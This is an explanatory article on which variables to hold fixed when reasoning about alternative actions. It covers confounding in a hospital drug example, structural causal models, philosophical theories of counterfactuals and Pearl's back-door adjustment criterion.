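# Choosing which variables to hold fixed when an AI reasons about alternative actions

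## Why the answer depends on what is held fixed

Reasoning about alternative actions means working out what would happen if an agent did one thing rather than another, as a doctor does when choosing between treatments or an AI system does when recommending one. At most one of the actions will take place, so the reasoner has to consider at least one situation that never arises and settle which features of the real situation carry over into it. The candidates are the background variables, meaning everything about the situation other than the action and the outcome. Some of them stay constant in the comparison and others vary, even if nobody has chosen which, and changing which ones stay constant can reverse the ranking of the actions. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from causal inference, the field of statistics and computer science concerned with predicting the effects of actions from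 data.

### One drug, three answers

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether to give a drug to patients with an infection. The system has records of 1,000 past patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors gave the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The fever went away in 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients, regardless of severity. Among mild cases, 95% recovered if the fever went away and 75% if it stayed. Among severe cases, the figures were 55% and 35%.

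Write A for the drug, S for severity, M for whether the fever goes and Y for recovery, each equal to 1 for yes (or severe) and 0 for no (or mild). The recovery rate in each group follows by averaging over the two courses the fever can take. For mild patients on the drug it is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.90. The same sum for the other groups gives:

| Group | Patients | Fever goes | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
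| Mild, drug | 100 | 75% | 90% |
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 25% | 80% |
| Severe, drug | 400 | 75% | 50% |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 25% | 40% |

If the system holds nothing fixed, it compares all 500 treated patients with all 500 untreated ones. Of the treated, 90 mild and 200 severe patients recovered, for a recovery rate of 58%. Of the untreated, 320 mild and 40 severe patients recovered, for a rate of 72%. The treated patients' rate is 14 percentage points lower, so the drug looks harmful.

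If the AI holds severity fixed, it compares mild patients with mild patients and severe patients with severe patients. In both groups, the recovery rate is 10 points higher with the drug. Since half of all patients are severe, the average recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 70% with the drug and 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 60% without it, a difference of +10 points.

If the AI also holds fever fixed, it compares, for example, treated and untreated severe patients whose fever went away. In both groups, 55% recovered. The difference is 0 in every such comparison, so the drug looks useless.

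Each of these figures is the right answer to some question. An insurer who knows only that a patient is on the drug, and wants to forecast recovery, should use the 58%, since being on the drug is a sign of serious illness. A pharmacologist who wants to know whether the drug helps by any route other than reducing fever should use the 0. The hospital wants to know what giving the drug would do. Giving it doesn't change how severe the infection already was, so the comparison should hold severity fixed. The drug helps by changing the fever, so the comparison should let fever vary. Only the +10 meets both conditions. A system that acted on the −14 would withhold a drug that produces 100 extra recoveries in every 1,000 patients.

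The −14 and the +10 come from the same four recovery rates and differ only in the weights. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give the general version in *Causal Inference*. The raw comparison weights the treated rates by the mix of severities among the treated (here 80% severe) and the untreated rates by the mix among the untreated (20% severe). The adjusted comparison weights both by the mix in the whole population.

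The same pattern appears in the 2026 study *Association between plasma transfusion and in-hospital mortality in severe pneumonia*. Patients who received plasma had 4.69 times the odds of dying in hospital, but they were already much sicker. When the researchers matched recipients with similar non-recipients, the odds ratio fell to 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 3.92. That range includes both no association and serious harm, and the two groups may still have differed in important ways that the hospital didn't measure. The drug example is simpler because only severity needs to be held fixed, and the records contain it.

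The error can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) construct a case in which 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones do, but 25% would survive if everyone were treated and 40% if no one were. In their model, doctors tend to prescribe the drug for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Those patients do well on the drug, but it kills the others.

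### Causal graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph for the drug example has four arrows: S → A, because doctors consider severity when they prescribe; S → Y, because severe cases recover less often; A → M, because the drug lowers fever; and M → Y, because losing the fever helps recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Fever is a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome. Because the graph has no arrow directly from A to Y, the drug affects recovery only through fever.

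A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the model does not explain, such as a patient's constitution or plain luck. If U1 to U4 are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, these equations reproduce the hospital's records:

- S = 1 if U1 < 0.5
- A = 1 if U2 < 0.2 + 0.6 S
- M = 1 if U3 < 0.25 + 0.5 A
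- Y = 1 if U4 < 0.75 − 0.4 S + 0.2 M

The three answers follow from the coefficients. The drug raises the chance that the fever goes away by 0.5, and losing the fever raises the chance of recovery by 0.2, so the drug's effect is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The share of severe cases is 0.6 higher among treated patients, and severity lowers the chance of recovery by 0.4, which contributes 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24. The raw difference is therefore 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14. Holding severity fixed removes the −0.24 and leaves 0.10, the effect the hospital wanted to know. Holding fever fixed as well removes that effect and leaves 0.

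Conditioning means looking only at cases where a variable has a certain value. P(Y=1 | A=1), the chance of recovery among patients who got the drug, is 0.58. An intervention, written do(A=1), sets the variable from outside. In the model, this means replacing the equation for A with A = 1 and leaving the other three equations unchanged. Severity then no longer affects who gets the drug, half the treated patients have severe illness, and P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is 0.70. P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) is 0.60.

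An intervention therefore also holds the other equations and the noise terms fixed, rather than the values of individual variables. Severity stays the same because nothing upstream of it has changed, while fever and recovery respond. Someone with the full model would never have to choose which variables to hold fixed. The hospital has to choose because it has records but not the equations, and must find a comparison within those records that gives the same result as the intervention would. Conditioning on severity and then averaging over the distribution of severity in the population gives that result here. Statisticians therefore call {S} a valid adjustment set, and they can use graphical rules to recognise such sets.

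This reasoning depends on the remaining equations staying the same, an assumption Wang and colleagues call autonomy. They note that it can fail. Patients may behave differently because they know they are being treated, or the treatment may change how the hospital measures the outcome. The equation for Y under do(A=1) would then differ from the one that generated the records, and conditioning on severity would not correct for the difference.

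### Why the data do not settle the matter

Suppose the numbers in the table above stay the same, but S is now a dangerous complication that appears after the decision to treat, in 80% of patients who get the drug and 20% of those who do not. The arrow between S and A now runs from A to S, which makes S a mediator. Treating everyone would produce 58% recovery, compared with 72% if no one were treated. The correct answer is therefore −14 percentage points, and holding S fixed would hide the harm the drug does by causing the complication.

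The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes this point with two stories in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013). Simpson's paradox is an association that reverses, appears or vanishes when a population is split into groups. In one story, the third variable is the patient's gender, which a drug cannot change. In the other, it is blood pressure after treatment, which a drug can change. The figures are the same, but the right choice is separate tables in the gender story and a combined table in the blood-pressure story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), statistics alone cannot distinguish the two causal structures, because either could have produced any data that the other produced. Data from more patients would therefore not show which structure is correct.

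Knowing that the drug cannot change the third variable does help. Pearl proves in a "sure-thing" theorem that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. The table doesn't contain the causal knowledge that the drug has no influence on how severe the infection was at the start, but anyone who has that knowledge can conclude that the drug helps overall, and that the −14 must come from who received it.

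Holding more variables fixed can make the answer less accurate. In 1979 the philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed judging a cause against a background that fixes all the other causes of the effect, but even she left out the variables that lie between cause and effect. The drug example shows why. A case from Germund Hesslow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, shows the danger more clearly because the result is misleading but not zero. Contraceptive pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A researcher who holds pregnancy fixed leaves out the pill's protective effect and makes it look more dangerous than it is.

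Adding more variables may not bring the estimate closer to the truth in other cases either. Pearl describes a graph with five background variables in which conditioning on them one after another can reverse the association at every step, while the right answer alternates between the split data and the pooled data.

### Three ways to hold a variable fixed

"Holding fever fixed" can mean three operations, and they do not always give the same result.

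Conditioning on fever means selecting the cases in which fever has a certain value. Among all patients whose fever went away, 63% of the treated and 87% of the untreated recovered, a difference of −24 percentage points. This difference excludes the drug's benefit and is due entirely to the distortion from severity. Selecting on severity as well brings the difference to 0.

One can instead imagine setting the fever from outside, for example by cooling every patient by some other means. Recovery is then 75% across the population whether or not they also get the drug. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, calls the resulting difference the controlled direct effect:

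E(Y | do(A=1), do(M=m)) − E(Y | do(A=0), do(M=m))

Here it is 0 for both values of m, and selection also gave 0 once severity was included, but the two methods can disagree in other graphs. Suppose a strong immune system both clears fevers and speeds recovery, and nobody has measured it. An untreated patient whose fever went probably has a strong immune system, while a treated patient's fever may have gone because of the drug. Selecting patients whose fever went would then favour the untreated group and make the drug look harmful, even among patients with the same severity. Setting the fever from outside avoids this bias because it carries no information about anyone's immune system, but it is often impossible in practice. In *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2021) remark that doctors cannot easily fix a drug's downstream effects in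 the body, such as blood glucose, while changing the treatment.

The remaining option is to let the variable keep the value it has in the case at hand. Each patient keeps the fever course they would have had without the drug, and only the drug changes. Pearl calls the average difference this makes the natural direct effect. It is again 0 in the example, but it would differ from the controlled effect if the drug also raised recovery by 8 points in patients whose fever stays and by nothing in those whose fever goes. The controlled effect would then be 8 points with the fever fixed as present and 0 with it fixed as absent. The natural effect would be 6 points, because the fever stays in three quarters of untreated patients. American discrimination law uses a similar test. In a 1996 case that Pearl quotes, the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been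 of a different race "and everything else had been the same", which means keeping this employee's own qualifications rather than a standard set.

Von Kügelgen and his co-authors illustrated the differences with data from early 2020. Covid-19 killed a smaller share of confirmed cases in Italy than in China in every age group, but a larger share overall, because the Italian cases were much older. They treated age as a mediator between country and death. Changing the country from China to Italy raised the fatality rate when nothing was held fixed. It lowered the rate when age was fixed at 50 to 59, and it would also have lowered the rate for the Chinese patients overall if they had kept their actual ages. They posed a separate question for each result, and which country did better depends on the question.

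Holding the actual values of a case fixed matters most when the question is about a single event that has already happened. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, guessing tails instead of heads has no effect on your winnings. But this coin landed tails, and if that stays fixed, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. The average and case-specific answers also differ in the model that Bareinboim and his co-authors built. Treating everybody would give 25% survival, but only about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they received the drug. Their deaths are evidence about their noise terms, which stay fixed in the counterfactual. No experiment can measure this percentage directly, because patients who died untreated can't be given the drug afterward.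 A full structural model does determine it, through a three-step computation from the theory of counterfactuals.

### Two questions

Unlike the adviser in the example, a real system usually has neither a short list of variables nor someone to supply the graph. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, surveyed the training data of general-purpose medical models and found that only the smaller ones, which train on health records, learn from what happened to real patients after treatment. The large language models learn about treatments mostly from publications and guidelines, so much of what they learn about drug effects already reflects a human author's decision about what to hold fixed. A model that learns from records has to make that decision itself, and if it holds nothing fixed, it will report the −14.

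The rest of the subject depends on two questions. The first is what makes a choice of held-fixed variables correct, given that the same data can require opposite choices and a single phrase can refer to three operations. The second is whether a learned system, such as a search algorithm, a neural network, an agent acting in the world or a language model, can find a correct choice when nobody has drawn the graph for it.

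## Which facts stay the same in a counterfactual

A counterfactual is a sentence of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", such as "if the hospital had given this patient the drug, she would have recovered". Philosophers have tried since at least the 1940s to give a general rule for which facts about the real situation, such as the severity of her infection, stay the same in the imagined one.

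### Goodman's match

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman considered a match that nobody struck. It was dry and well made, it had plenty of oxygen around it, and it did not light. The following seems true:

(1) If someone had struck the match, it would have lit.

Striking a match does not guarantee a flame. The reasoning behind (1) also relies on the match's being dry and well made, on the oxygen, and on a law that any such match lights when struck. So one might propose that a counterfactual is true when the antecedent, the laws and some true background facts compatible with the antecedent together entail the rest. But the same law also supports an absurd conclusion:

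(2) If someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry.

We can derive (2) from the background facts that the match was well made, had oxygen and did not light. All three are true, and none contradicts the supposition that someone struck the match. A well-made match that has oxygen and fails to light when struck cannot be dry, so (2) passes the same test as (1).

The trouble with using "it did not light" is that it would have been false if someone had struck the match. Goodman therefore required background facts to be cotenable with the antecedent. A fact S is cotenable with A if it is not the case that S would have been false had A been true. As Chateaubriand (2011) remarks, this is circular, since it explains counterfactuals by means of another counterfactual. With the match, the circle has four steps:

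- (1) is true if dryness is cotenable with striking.
- Dryness is cotenable with striking if (2) is false.
- (2) is false if "it did not light" is not cotenable with striking.
- "It did not light" is not cotenable with striking if (1) is true.

The reasoning is equally circular for someone who starts by accepting (2). Dryness is then not cotenable, so (1) loses its support. That makes "it did not light" cotenable, and (2) follows. Both sets of answers fit the definition, so it gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

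### Lewis's closest worlds

In 1973 David Lewis proposed an analysis of counterfactuals that uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in the worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. The facts that stay the same are whatever those worlds share with ours, so the analysis needs no list of background facts.

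A counterfactual world cannot match the actual world in everything except the antecedent. *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2016) quotes at length Lewis's example, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". If the tracks in the sand stay as they are, tailless kangaroos must have made tail marks in some other way. If the kangaroos' genes stay as they are, genes must work differently. Preserving one fact exactly means changing others, so the analysis needs a measure of overall similarity.

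According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), philosophers first developed similarity analyses to study the logic of counterfactuals, and using them to decide which particular counterfactuals are true drew intense criticism. Kit Fine raised a famous objection in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. If he had pressed it, it seems there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses it and a tiny miracle stops the signal is far more like ours than a world in ruins is. So in the ordinary sense of similarity, David Lewis's similarity analysis implies that pressing the button would have been harmless.

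Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranked list of what makes a world similar to ours:

1. It has no large, widespread violations of our laws of nature.
2. It matches our world exactly over as large a region of space and time as possible.
3. It has no small, local violations of our laws.
4. It resembles our world approximately. This counts for little or nothing.

On this ranking, the closest world where Nixon presses the button matches ours exactly until shortly beforehand. A small violation of the laws of nature then leads him to press it, and everything afterward, including the launch, follows those laws. Stopping the signal would take another small violation and would not restore an exact match, because Nixon would still remember pressing the button and his fingerprint would still be on it. Removing every trace would take a large and widespread violation, which is the worst kind of departure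 on the list. The world where the holocaust happens is therefore closer to ours than either of these alternatives.

The list gives the right verdict here, but Lewis admitted that ranking exact match above approximate match is not intuitively obvious. He chose the ranking to fit counterfactuals that people already accept, and it may not fit even those. After an egg fries, a tiny change to the state of the kitchen, traced backward under the laws, can lead to a history in which nobody cracked the egg. That world matches our entire later history with only one small miracle, so the list gives no clear reason to prefer worlds that match our past.

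### Morgenbesser's coin

The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser devised a simpler problem. Someone offers you a bet that a coin will land heads. You decline, the coin is tossed by a truly random process, and it lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet, you would have won.

On Lewis's ranking, it is not true that you would have won if you had bet. The coin lands heads in some worlds where you bet and tails in others. Both kinds of world match ours exactly until the bet, and neither needs an extra violation of law. The heads worlds resemble ours more afterward, but only approximately, because in them you have placed a bet and won money. The two kinds tie, and you win only in the heads worlds.

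The obvious remedy is to hold the coin's result fixed, because betting has no influence on it. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) defines causal counterfactuals as those that hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence and let the antecedent's effects vary. Let B be 1 if you bet and 0 if not, let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let W = B × H be your winnings in dollars. In reality, B = 0 and H = 1. Changing B to 1 leaves H at 1, so W = 1.

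The same rule applies to the match and the button. Striking a match has no influence on how dry it was, so we hold its dryness fixed. Whether it lights depends on the striking, so we don't hold fixed the fact that it did not light. Likewise, we hold fixed the wiring of Nixon's button but not the missile's position.

This breaks Goodman's circle, but only for someone who already knows what influences what. If influence itself depends on which counterfactuals are true, the circle returns. Gallow thinks this circle would not be vicious, but he tries to avoid it. He starts with worlds that differ only slightly from ours at the time of the antecedent, and asks which equations between variables hold in all of them. In some nearby worlds where you bet, the coin lands heads, and in others it lands tails, so the result is not a function of your betting. Betting therefore does not influence the coin,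 and we can hold the coin's actual result fixed.

### Writing down what stays fixed

Speakers rarely state what they are holding fixed. Girard and Triplett make it an explicit part of the conditional, writing [φ, Γ]ψ for "if φ were the case, ψ would be the case, other things in Γ being equal", where Γ is a finite set of statements. To evaluate the conditional, they discard every world where any statement in Γ has a different truth value than in ours, then apply Lewis's test to the remaining worlds. If Γ is empty, the result is Lewis's original conditional.

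They apply this to Nixon's button while accepting Fine's view of which worlds are most similar. Γ contains one statement, "a miracle prevents the launch". It is false in our world, so worlds where it is true are excluded. In the closest remaining world where Nixon presses the button, there is a holocaust, so the counterfactual is true without using Lewis's list.

Someone still has to choose Γ, and Girard and Triplett consider a uniform rule for doing so from the logician Georg Henrik von Wright. The rule holds fixed every basic statement that appears in neither half of the conditional. Their model has four basic statements: Nixon presses the button, the missile launches, a miracle prevents the launch, and a holocaust occurs. For "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a holocaust", the rule therefore holds both "no miracle" and "no launch" fixed. But the model has no world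 where Nixon presses the button and neither a miracle nor a launch follows, so "there would have been a holocaust" and "there would not have been a holocaust" are both trivially true.

Two weaker readings of "other things equal" avoid the contradiction but disagree with each other:

| How closely a world must agree with ours | Γ contains only the miracle | Γ also contains the launch |
|---|---|---|
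| On every statement in Γ | Holocaust | Both answers, trivially |
| On as many statements as possible | Holocaust | No holocaust |
| On a set of statements that no other world's set strictly contains | Holocaust | Neither answer |

When Γ contains both statements, a holocaust world agrees with ours only about the miracle, and a miracle world agrees only about the launch. Counting the preserved statements therefore gives a tie, which Fine's similarity ordering breaks in favour of the miracle world. If we compare the sets of preserved statements instead, neither contains the other, so both kinds of world count as closest and neither counterfactual is true.

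Girard and Triplett prefer to keep only the miracle fixed, because Fine's story makes sense only if the launch can vary. More generally, they conclude that the statements held fixed, Γ, must be independent of the antecedent. Their notation makes the choice of Γ explicit, but choosing well still requires knowing what pressing the button affects.

### Infer, intervene, predict

A structural causal model supplies that knowledge in a form that a computer can use. Judea Pearl's procedure for evaluating a counterfactual in such a model has three steps:

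1. Infer the noise terms from what actually happened.
2. Intervene by replacing the antecedent's equation with the supposed value.
3. Predict the outcome from the changed equations and the inferred noise terms.

Pearl illustrates it with a firing squad. A court may order an execution (U = 1). The captain signals if the court gives the order, two riflemen A and B fire if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if either of them fires:

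- C = U
- A = C
- B = C
- D = A or B

Suppose a firing squad has killed a prisoner, and we ask whether he would have lived if rifleman A had held his fire. In this model the prisoner dies only if there was an order, so U, which represents the order, is 1. The intervention replaces A = C, the rule that A fires when the captain signals, with A = 0. The order still leads the captain to signal and B to fire, so the prisoner would have died anyway. An observer who had learned only that A did not fire would naturally conclude that the captain gave no signal and the prisoner was alive.

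The inference step also changes the answer when the noise terms remain uncertain. Suppose the court gives the order with probability 0.5, and A has an independent 10% chance of firing out of nerves whatever the captain does. The prisoner then dies with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Given that he died, the probability of an order is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. Had A held his fire, the prisoner would have lived only if there was no order, so his chance of survival would have been about 9%. For a new prisoner whose fate is unknown, stopping A from firing gives a 50% chance of survival. The two figures differ because the first prisoner's death is evidence of an order, and the counterfactual holds the order fixed.

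### Variables that do not respond to a decision

Pearl's procedure takes the noise terms and the idea of an intervention as given. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, object that recognising an intervention already requires causal knowledge. Suppose you test whether feeling wealthy makes a person happy by giving him a large sum that he knows is stolen. The money may also affect his happiness directly, and you have to know whether it does before you can treat the gift as an intervention only on how wealthy he feels.

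They start instead with a person who has a decision to make. The basic ingredients are the available acts, their consequences and the possible states of the world, where a state and an act together settle every consequence. For a smoker who may or may not get cancer, there are four states to distinguish:

| State | If the smoker continues | If the smoker quits |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy either way | Healthy | Healthy |
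| Cancer either way | Ill | Ill |
| Smoking causes cancer | Ill | Healthy |
| Smoking prevents cancer | Healthy | Ill |

Comparing the acts means keeping the state (the row) fixed and changing the act (the column). A variable is unresponsive to the decision if, in every state the decision maker considers possible, it has the same value whichever act she chooses. In the drug example, severity is unresponsive to the hospital's decision to treat, while fever and recovery are responsive.

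Heckerman and Shachter also define a limited form. Let X[w, d] be the value that X takes in state w under act d. Then X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by Y if, for every possible state w and any two acts d₁ and d₂,

Y[w, d₁] = Y[w, d₂] implies X[w, d₁] = X[w, d₂].

In their example, a doctor recommends for or against a treatment, and the patient may or may not follow the advice. If the recommendation doesn't change whether the patient takes the treatment, it doesn't change whether he is cured. The cure is therefore unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the treatment. Similarly, recovery in the drug example is unresponsive to the drug in states limited by fever, because the drug affects recovery only through fever.

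In Heckerman and Shachter's approach, what causes what depends on which decisions are available. For example, a person's sex may be a cause of breast cancer with respect to genetic surgery at conception but not with respect to a sex-change operation at birth. They consider this more precise because anyone making a causal claim must name the change they have in mind.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

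A smoker who quits cannot observe which of the four states she is in, and experiments on other people may not reveal it either. Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, that nobody sees. Let A be an action and Y its outcome, and consider two models:

- Y = U, so the action has no effect.
- Y = A xor U, which means that Y is 1 when exactly one of A and U is 1.

In both models, Y is 1 half the time, whether A = 0 or A = 1. A randomised experiment of any size would produce the same data from either model.

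Both models imply that U = 0 for someone with A = 0 and Y = 0. If A had been 1, Y would still have been 0 under Y = U, but 1 under Y = A xor U.

The smoking table shows how this can happen. Let A = 1 mean continuing to smoke and Y = 1 mean cancer. If Y = U, half the population gets cancer and half stays healthy, whether or not they smoke. If Y = A xor U, smoking causes cancer in half the population and prevents it in the other half, so the average effect is zero. Both models hold U fixed, but U represents the person's outcome in the first and whether the outcome differs from the action in the second.

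Someone advising a new smoker about cancer risk can ignore the difference, as long as nothing reveals the smoker's U. But a court deciding whether smoking caused a particular person's cancer would need to know more about the mechanism than the experiment shows.

### Changing the past instead of the equations

Pearl's procedure keeps the noise terms and changes an equation. People sometimes backtrack instead, which means they keep the equations and let earlier facts differ so as to bring about the supposed change. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave the example of someone looking out of a tenth-floor window with concrete below. "If I had jumped, I would have died" seems right. But someone with no wish to die might also backtrack and say "if I had jumped, there would have been a safety net".

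von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work this out for structural causal models. All the equations stay as they are, and the noise terms change as little as possible. In the original firing squad, if A had not fired, there must have been no order. B would not have fired either, and the prisoner would have lived.

Backtracking often allows several answers. One of their examples has three equations:

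- X = U₁
- Y = X + U₂
- Z = X + Y + U₃

The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? With an intervention on Y, X stays at 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With backtracking, X + U₂ has to equal 3, and there are infinitely many ways to arrange that. If U₃ stays the same, three of them are:

| What changes | X | U₂ | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
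| Only U₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only U₁, and X with it | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A backtracking answer needs a rule for which changes to the noise terms count as small, and von Kügelgen and colleagues let that rule depend on the purpose.

They present the two kinds of counterfactual as tools for different tasks, and quote the philosopher James Woodward making the same point. Backtracking suits diagnosis, where we ask what would have had to be different earlier for things to look different now. A mechanic who says "if the gauge read higher, the fuel pump would be working" is backtracking, while one who says "if the fuel pump were working, the gauge would read higher" is predicting forward. Intervention suits questions about what causes what, including what an action would achieve. If the hospital's AI system reasoned that an untreated patient would probably have had a milder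 infection, and attributed the difference in recovery to withholding the drug, it would repeat the mistake behind the −14 points.

Psychological experiments suggest that people switch between the two readings depending on context. A question such as "what if she had not taken the drug?" may therefore need clarifying before anyone computes an answer.

### Would the past or the laws have been different?

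An intervention changes an equation, and at the scale of a hospital or a firing squad that seems harmless. It is more puzzling if the equations are the laws of nature and those laws are deterministic, so that they and the early state of the universe together settle everything that happens. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, asks what would have been the case if you had blinked once more than you did while reading a sentence. Three claims look plausible:

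- **Past:** the distant past would have been the same.
- **Laws:** the laws of nature would still have held.
- **Closure:** if several things would have been true, so would whatever they jointly entail.

But the distant past and the laws together entail that you did not blink. By Closure, it follows that if you had blinked, you would not have blinked, so we have to reject at least one of the three claims.

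Lewis gives up Laws. On his view, if you had blinked, history would have been exactly the same until just before the blink, when a small miracle, probably in your brain, would have caused it. The problem is that your blinking would have required a violation of the actual laws, even though blinking doesn't seem to give anyone influence over physics.

Lewis's view doesn't hold the whole past fixed either. Dorr imagines someone who was in his kitchen at noon and asks what would have happened if he had begun driving at noon. If everything before noon stayed the same, he would have jumped instantly from the kitchen to the car, and the surprise might well have made him crash. Lewis avoids this by placing the miracle earlier and letting the past differ for a short time before noon.

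Dorr gives up Past and keeps the laws. On his view, if you had blinked, the universe would have been different all the way back, but only in microscopic ways until shortly before the blink. Lewis had doubted that such histories exist, since small differences tend to grow quickly into large ones. Dorr replies that in the best deterministic theories, a history that starts close enough to the actual one stays as close to it as you like for as long as you like. The rapid growth of small differences then supports his view, because histories that are almost identical until a given moment can spread out widely just afterward, and some of them very likely include the blink.

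The drawback is that the early universe would have been different if you had blinked. Dorr denies that this makes your blink a cause of the early universe, because he thinks this kind of dependence isn't enough for causation. Lewis needs to say something similar about the short period before his miracle.

Larger changes are harder for Dorr. One example is the claim that if a big comet had hit Washington yesterday while everyone in line for the presidency was there, the United States would have had no president. No comet is close enough for a microscopic difference to have brought it there by yesterday, so its path would have had to differ for weeks or years. Astronomers would then have seen it coming, and the city would have had time to evacuate. Dorr can keep the claim by holding Earth's history roughly fixed, but the laws then require strange coincidences, such as air molecules deflecting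 the comet's light whenever an astronomer looks. Otherwise, he has to accept that the claim is false.

Gallow keeps both Past and Laws and gives up Closure. He uses one causal model with variables for your choice and for whether a miracle occurs, and another with variables for your choice and for the initial state of the universe. Your choice influences neither the laws nor the initial state, so the laws stay the same in the first model and the initial state stays the same in the second. He does not allow a single model to contain all three variables, because a correct model must permit every combination of their values, and a different choice is impossible if the initial state is the actual one and no miracle occurs.

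Gallow's account leaves an obvious question unanswered: if you had chosen differently, would either the past or the laws have been different? He has no model that includes your choice, the past and the laws together, and he is unsure whether the account can be extended to provide one. He also has to accept that two things would each have been true while what they jointly entail would not. This means giving up Closure, which Dorr considers worse than giving up either Past or Laws.

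The dispute makes no practical difference to a choice between treatments, because on all three accounts the severity of the infection stays the same and the fever can change. The accounts can lead to different recommendations when an agent bets on the laws of nature or on the exact state of the early universe. The philosopher Arif Ahmed uses such cases to argue against causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about.

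## Choosing an adjustment set when the causal graph is known

Pearl's three-step procedure requires every equation in the model. An adviser with only a causal graph and records of past cases needs a valid adjustment set instead. If the graph is correct, its arrows are enough to determine which sets are valid.

### How paths carry association

A path is a route between two variables that follows the graph's arrows, in either direction, and visits no variable twice. Whether it carries association depends on the variables along it and which of them the analyst conditions on.

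| Arrangement around the middle variable | Without conditioning on it | With conditioning on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: drug → fever → recovery | Open | Blocked |
| Fork: drug ← severity → recovery | Open | Blocked |
| Collider: sprinkler → wet grass ← rain | Blocked | Open |

The collider row comes from Ding and Miratrix (2014). *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* describes a lawn sprinkler on a timer. The timer runs regardless of the weather, so rain and the sprinkler are unrelated. But someone who sees wet grass on a sunny day will conclude that the sprinkler has been on. Among days with wet grass, ruling out one cause makes the other more likely, so the two become associated. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as muddy shoes, can also open the path.

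A path is blocked if it is blocked at any one variable. The review *Causal evidence in health decision making* gives the example A ← L → L₂ ← Y, where L₂ is a collider. Conditioning on L₂ alone opens this path, and conditioning on L as well blocks it again. If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, those two are independent given the set in every model with that graph.

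### The back-door criterion

On a causal path from action to outcome, every arrow points towards the outcome. A back-door path starts with an arrow into the action, as in drug ← severity → recovery, and any association it carries is not an effect of the action. To estimate the action's effect, an analyst has to block the back-door paths and leave the causal paths open.

Pearl's back-door criterion turns this into a test. A set Z passes if:

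1. Z contains no descendant of the action, meaning nothing that the action affects directly or indirectly.
2. Z blocks every back-door path from the action to the outcome.

Any set that passes is a valid adjustment set, and the adjustment formula gives the effect:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

We can see why by splitting the population into groups by the value of Z. The laws of probability give P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P(z | do(a)). The action doesn't affect Z, so P(z | do(a)) = P(z). Within each group, the back-door paths are blocked, so people who happened to receive a do as well, on average, as the whole group would if someone set the action to a. This means P(y | do(a), z) = P(y | a, z). Substituting both gives P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z). Weighting the groups by P(z | a) instead of P(z) would give the unadjusted P(y | a).

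The records must also contain examples of every action in every group. If doctors had treated all the severe cases, there would be no untreated severe patients for comparison, and one of the values the formula needs could not be estimated, however much data was collected.

Records can also leave some people out. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (Khan, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025) studies how patients' socioeconomic position affects whether a clinic lists them for a liver transplant. Only patients who completed a long evaluation received a decision, and poorer patients may drop out more often. Analyzing only the patients who finished means conditioning on completion, which can open noncausal paths. In the simplest case, the remedy is to estimate P(y | a, z) from the patients who finished and P(z) from all referred patients. This works if the variables in Z account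 for whatever else links completion to the outcome.

### A valid set that the criterion misses

Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, consider a drug, an outcome measured soon afterwards, and long-term alcohol abuse. Nobody knows whether the drinking began before or after the drug was taken. If it began before, it is a confounder that the analyst should adjust for. If it began after, the drug affects the drinking, but the drinking has had no time to affect the outcome.

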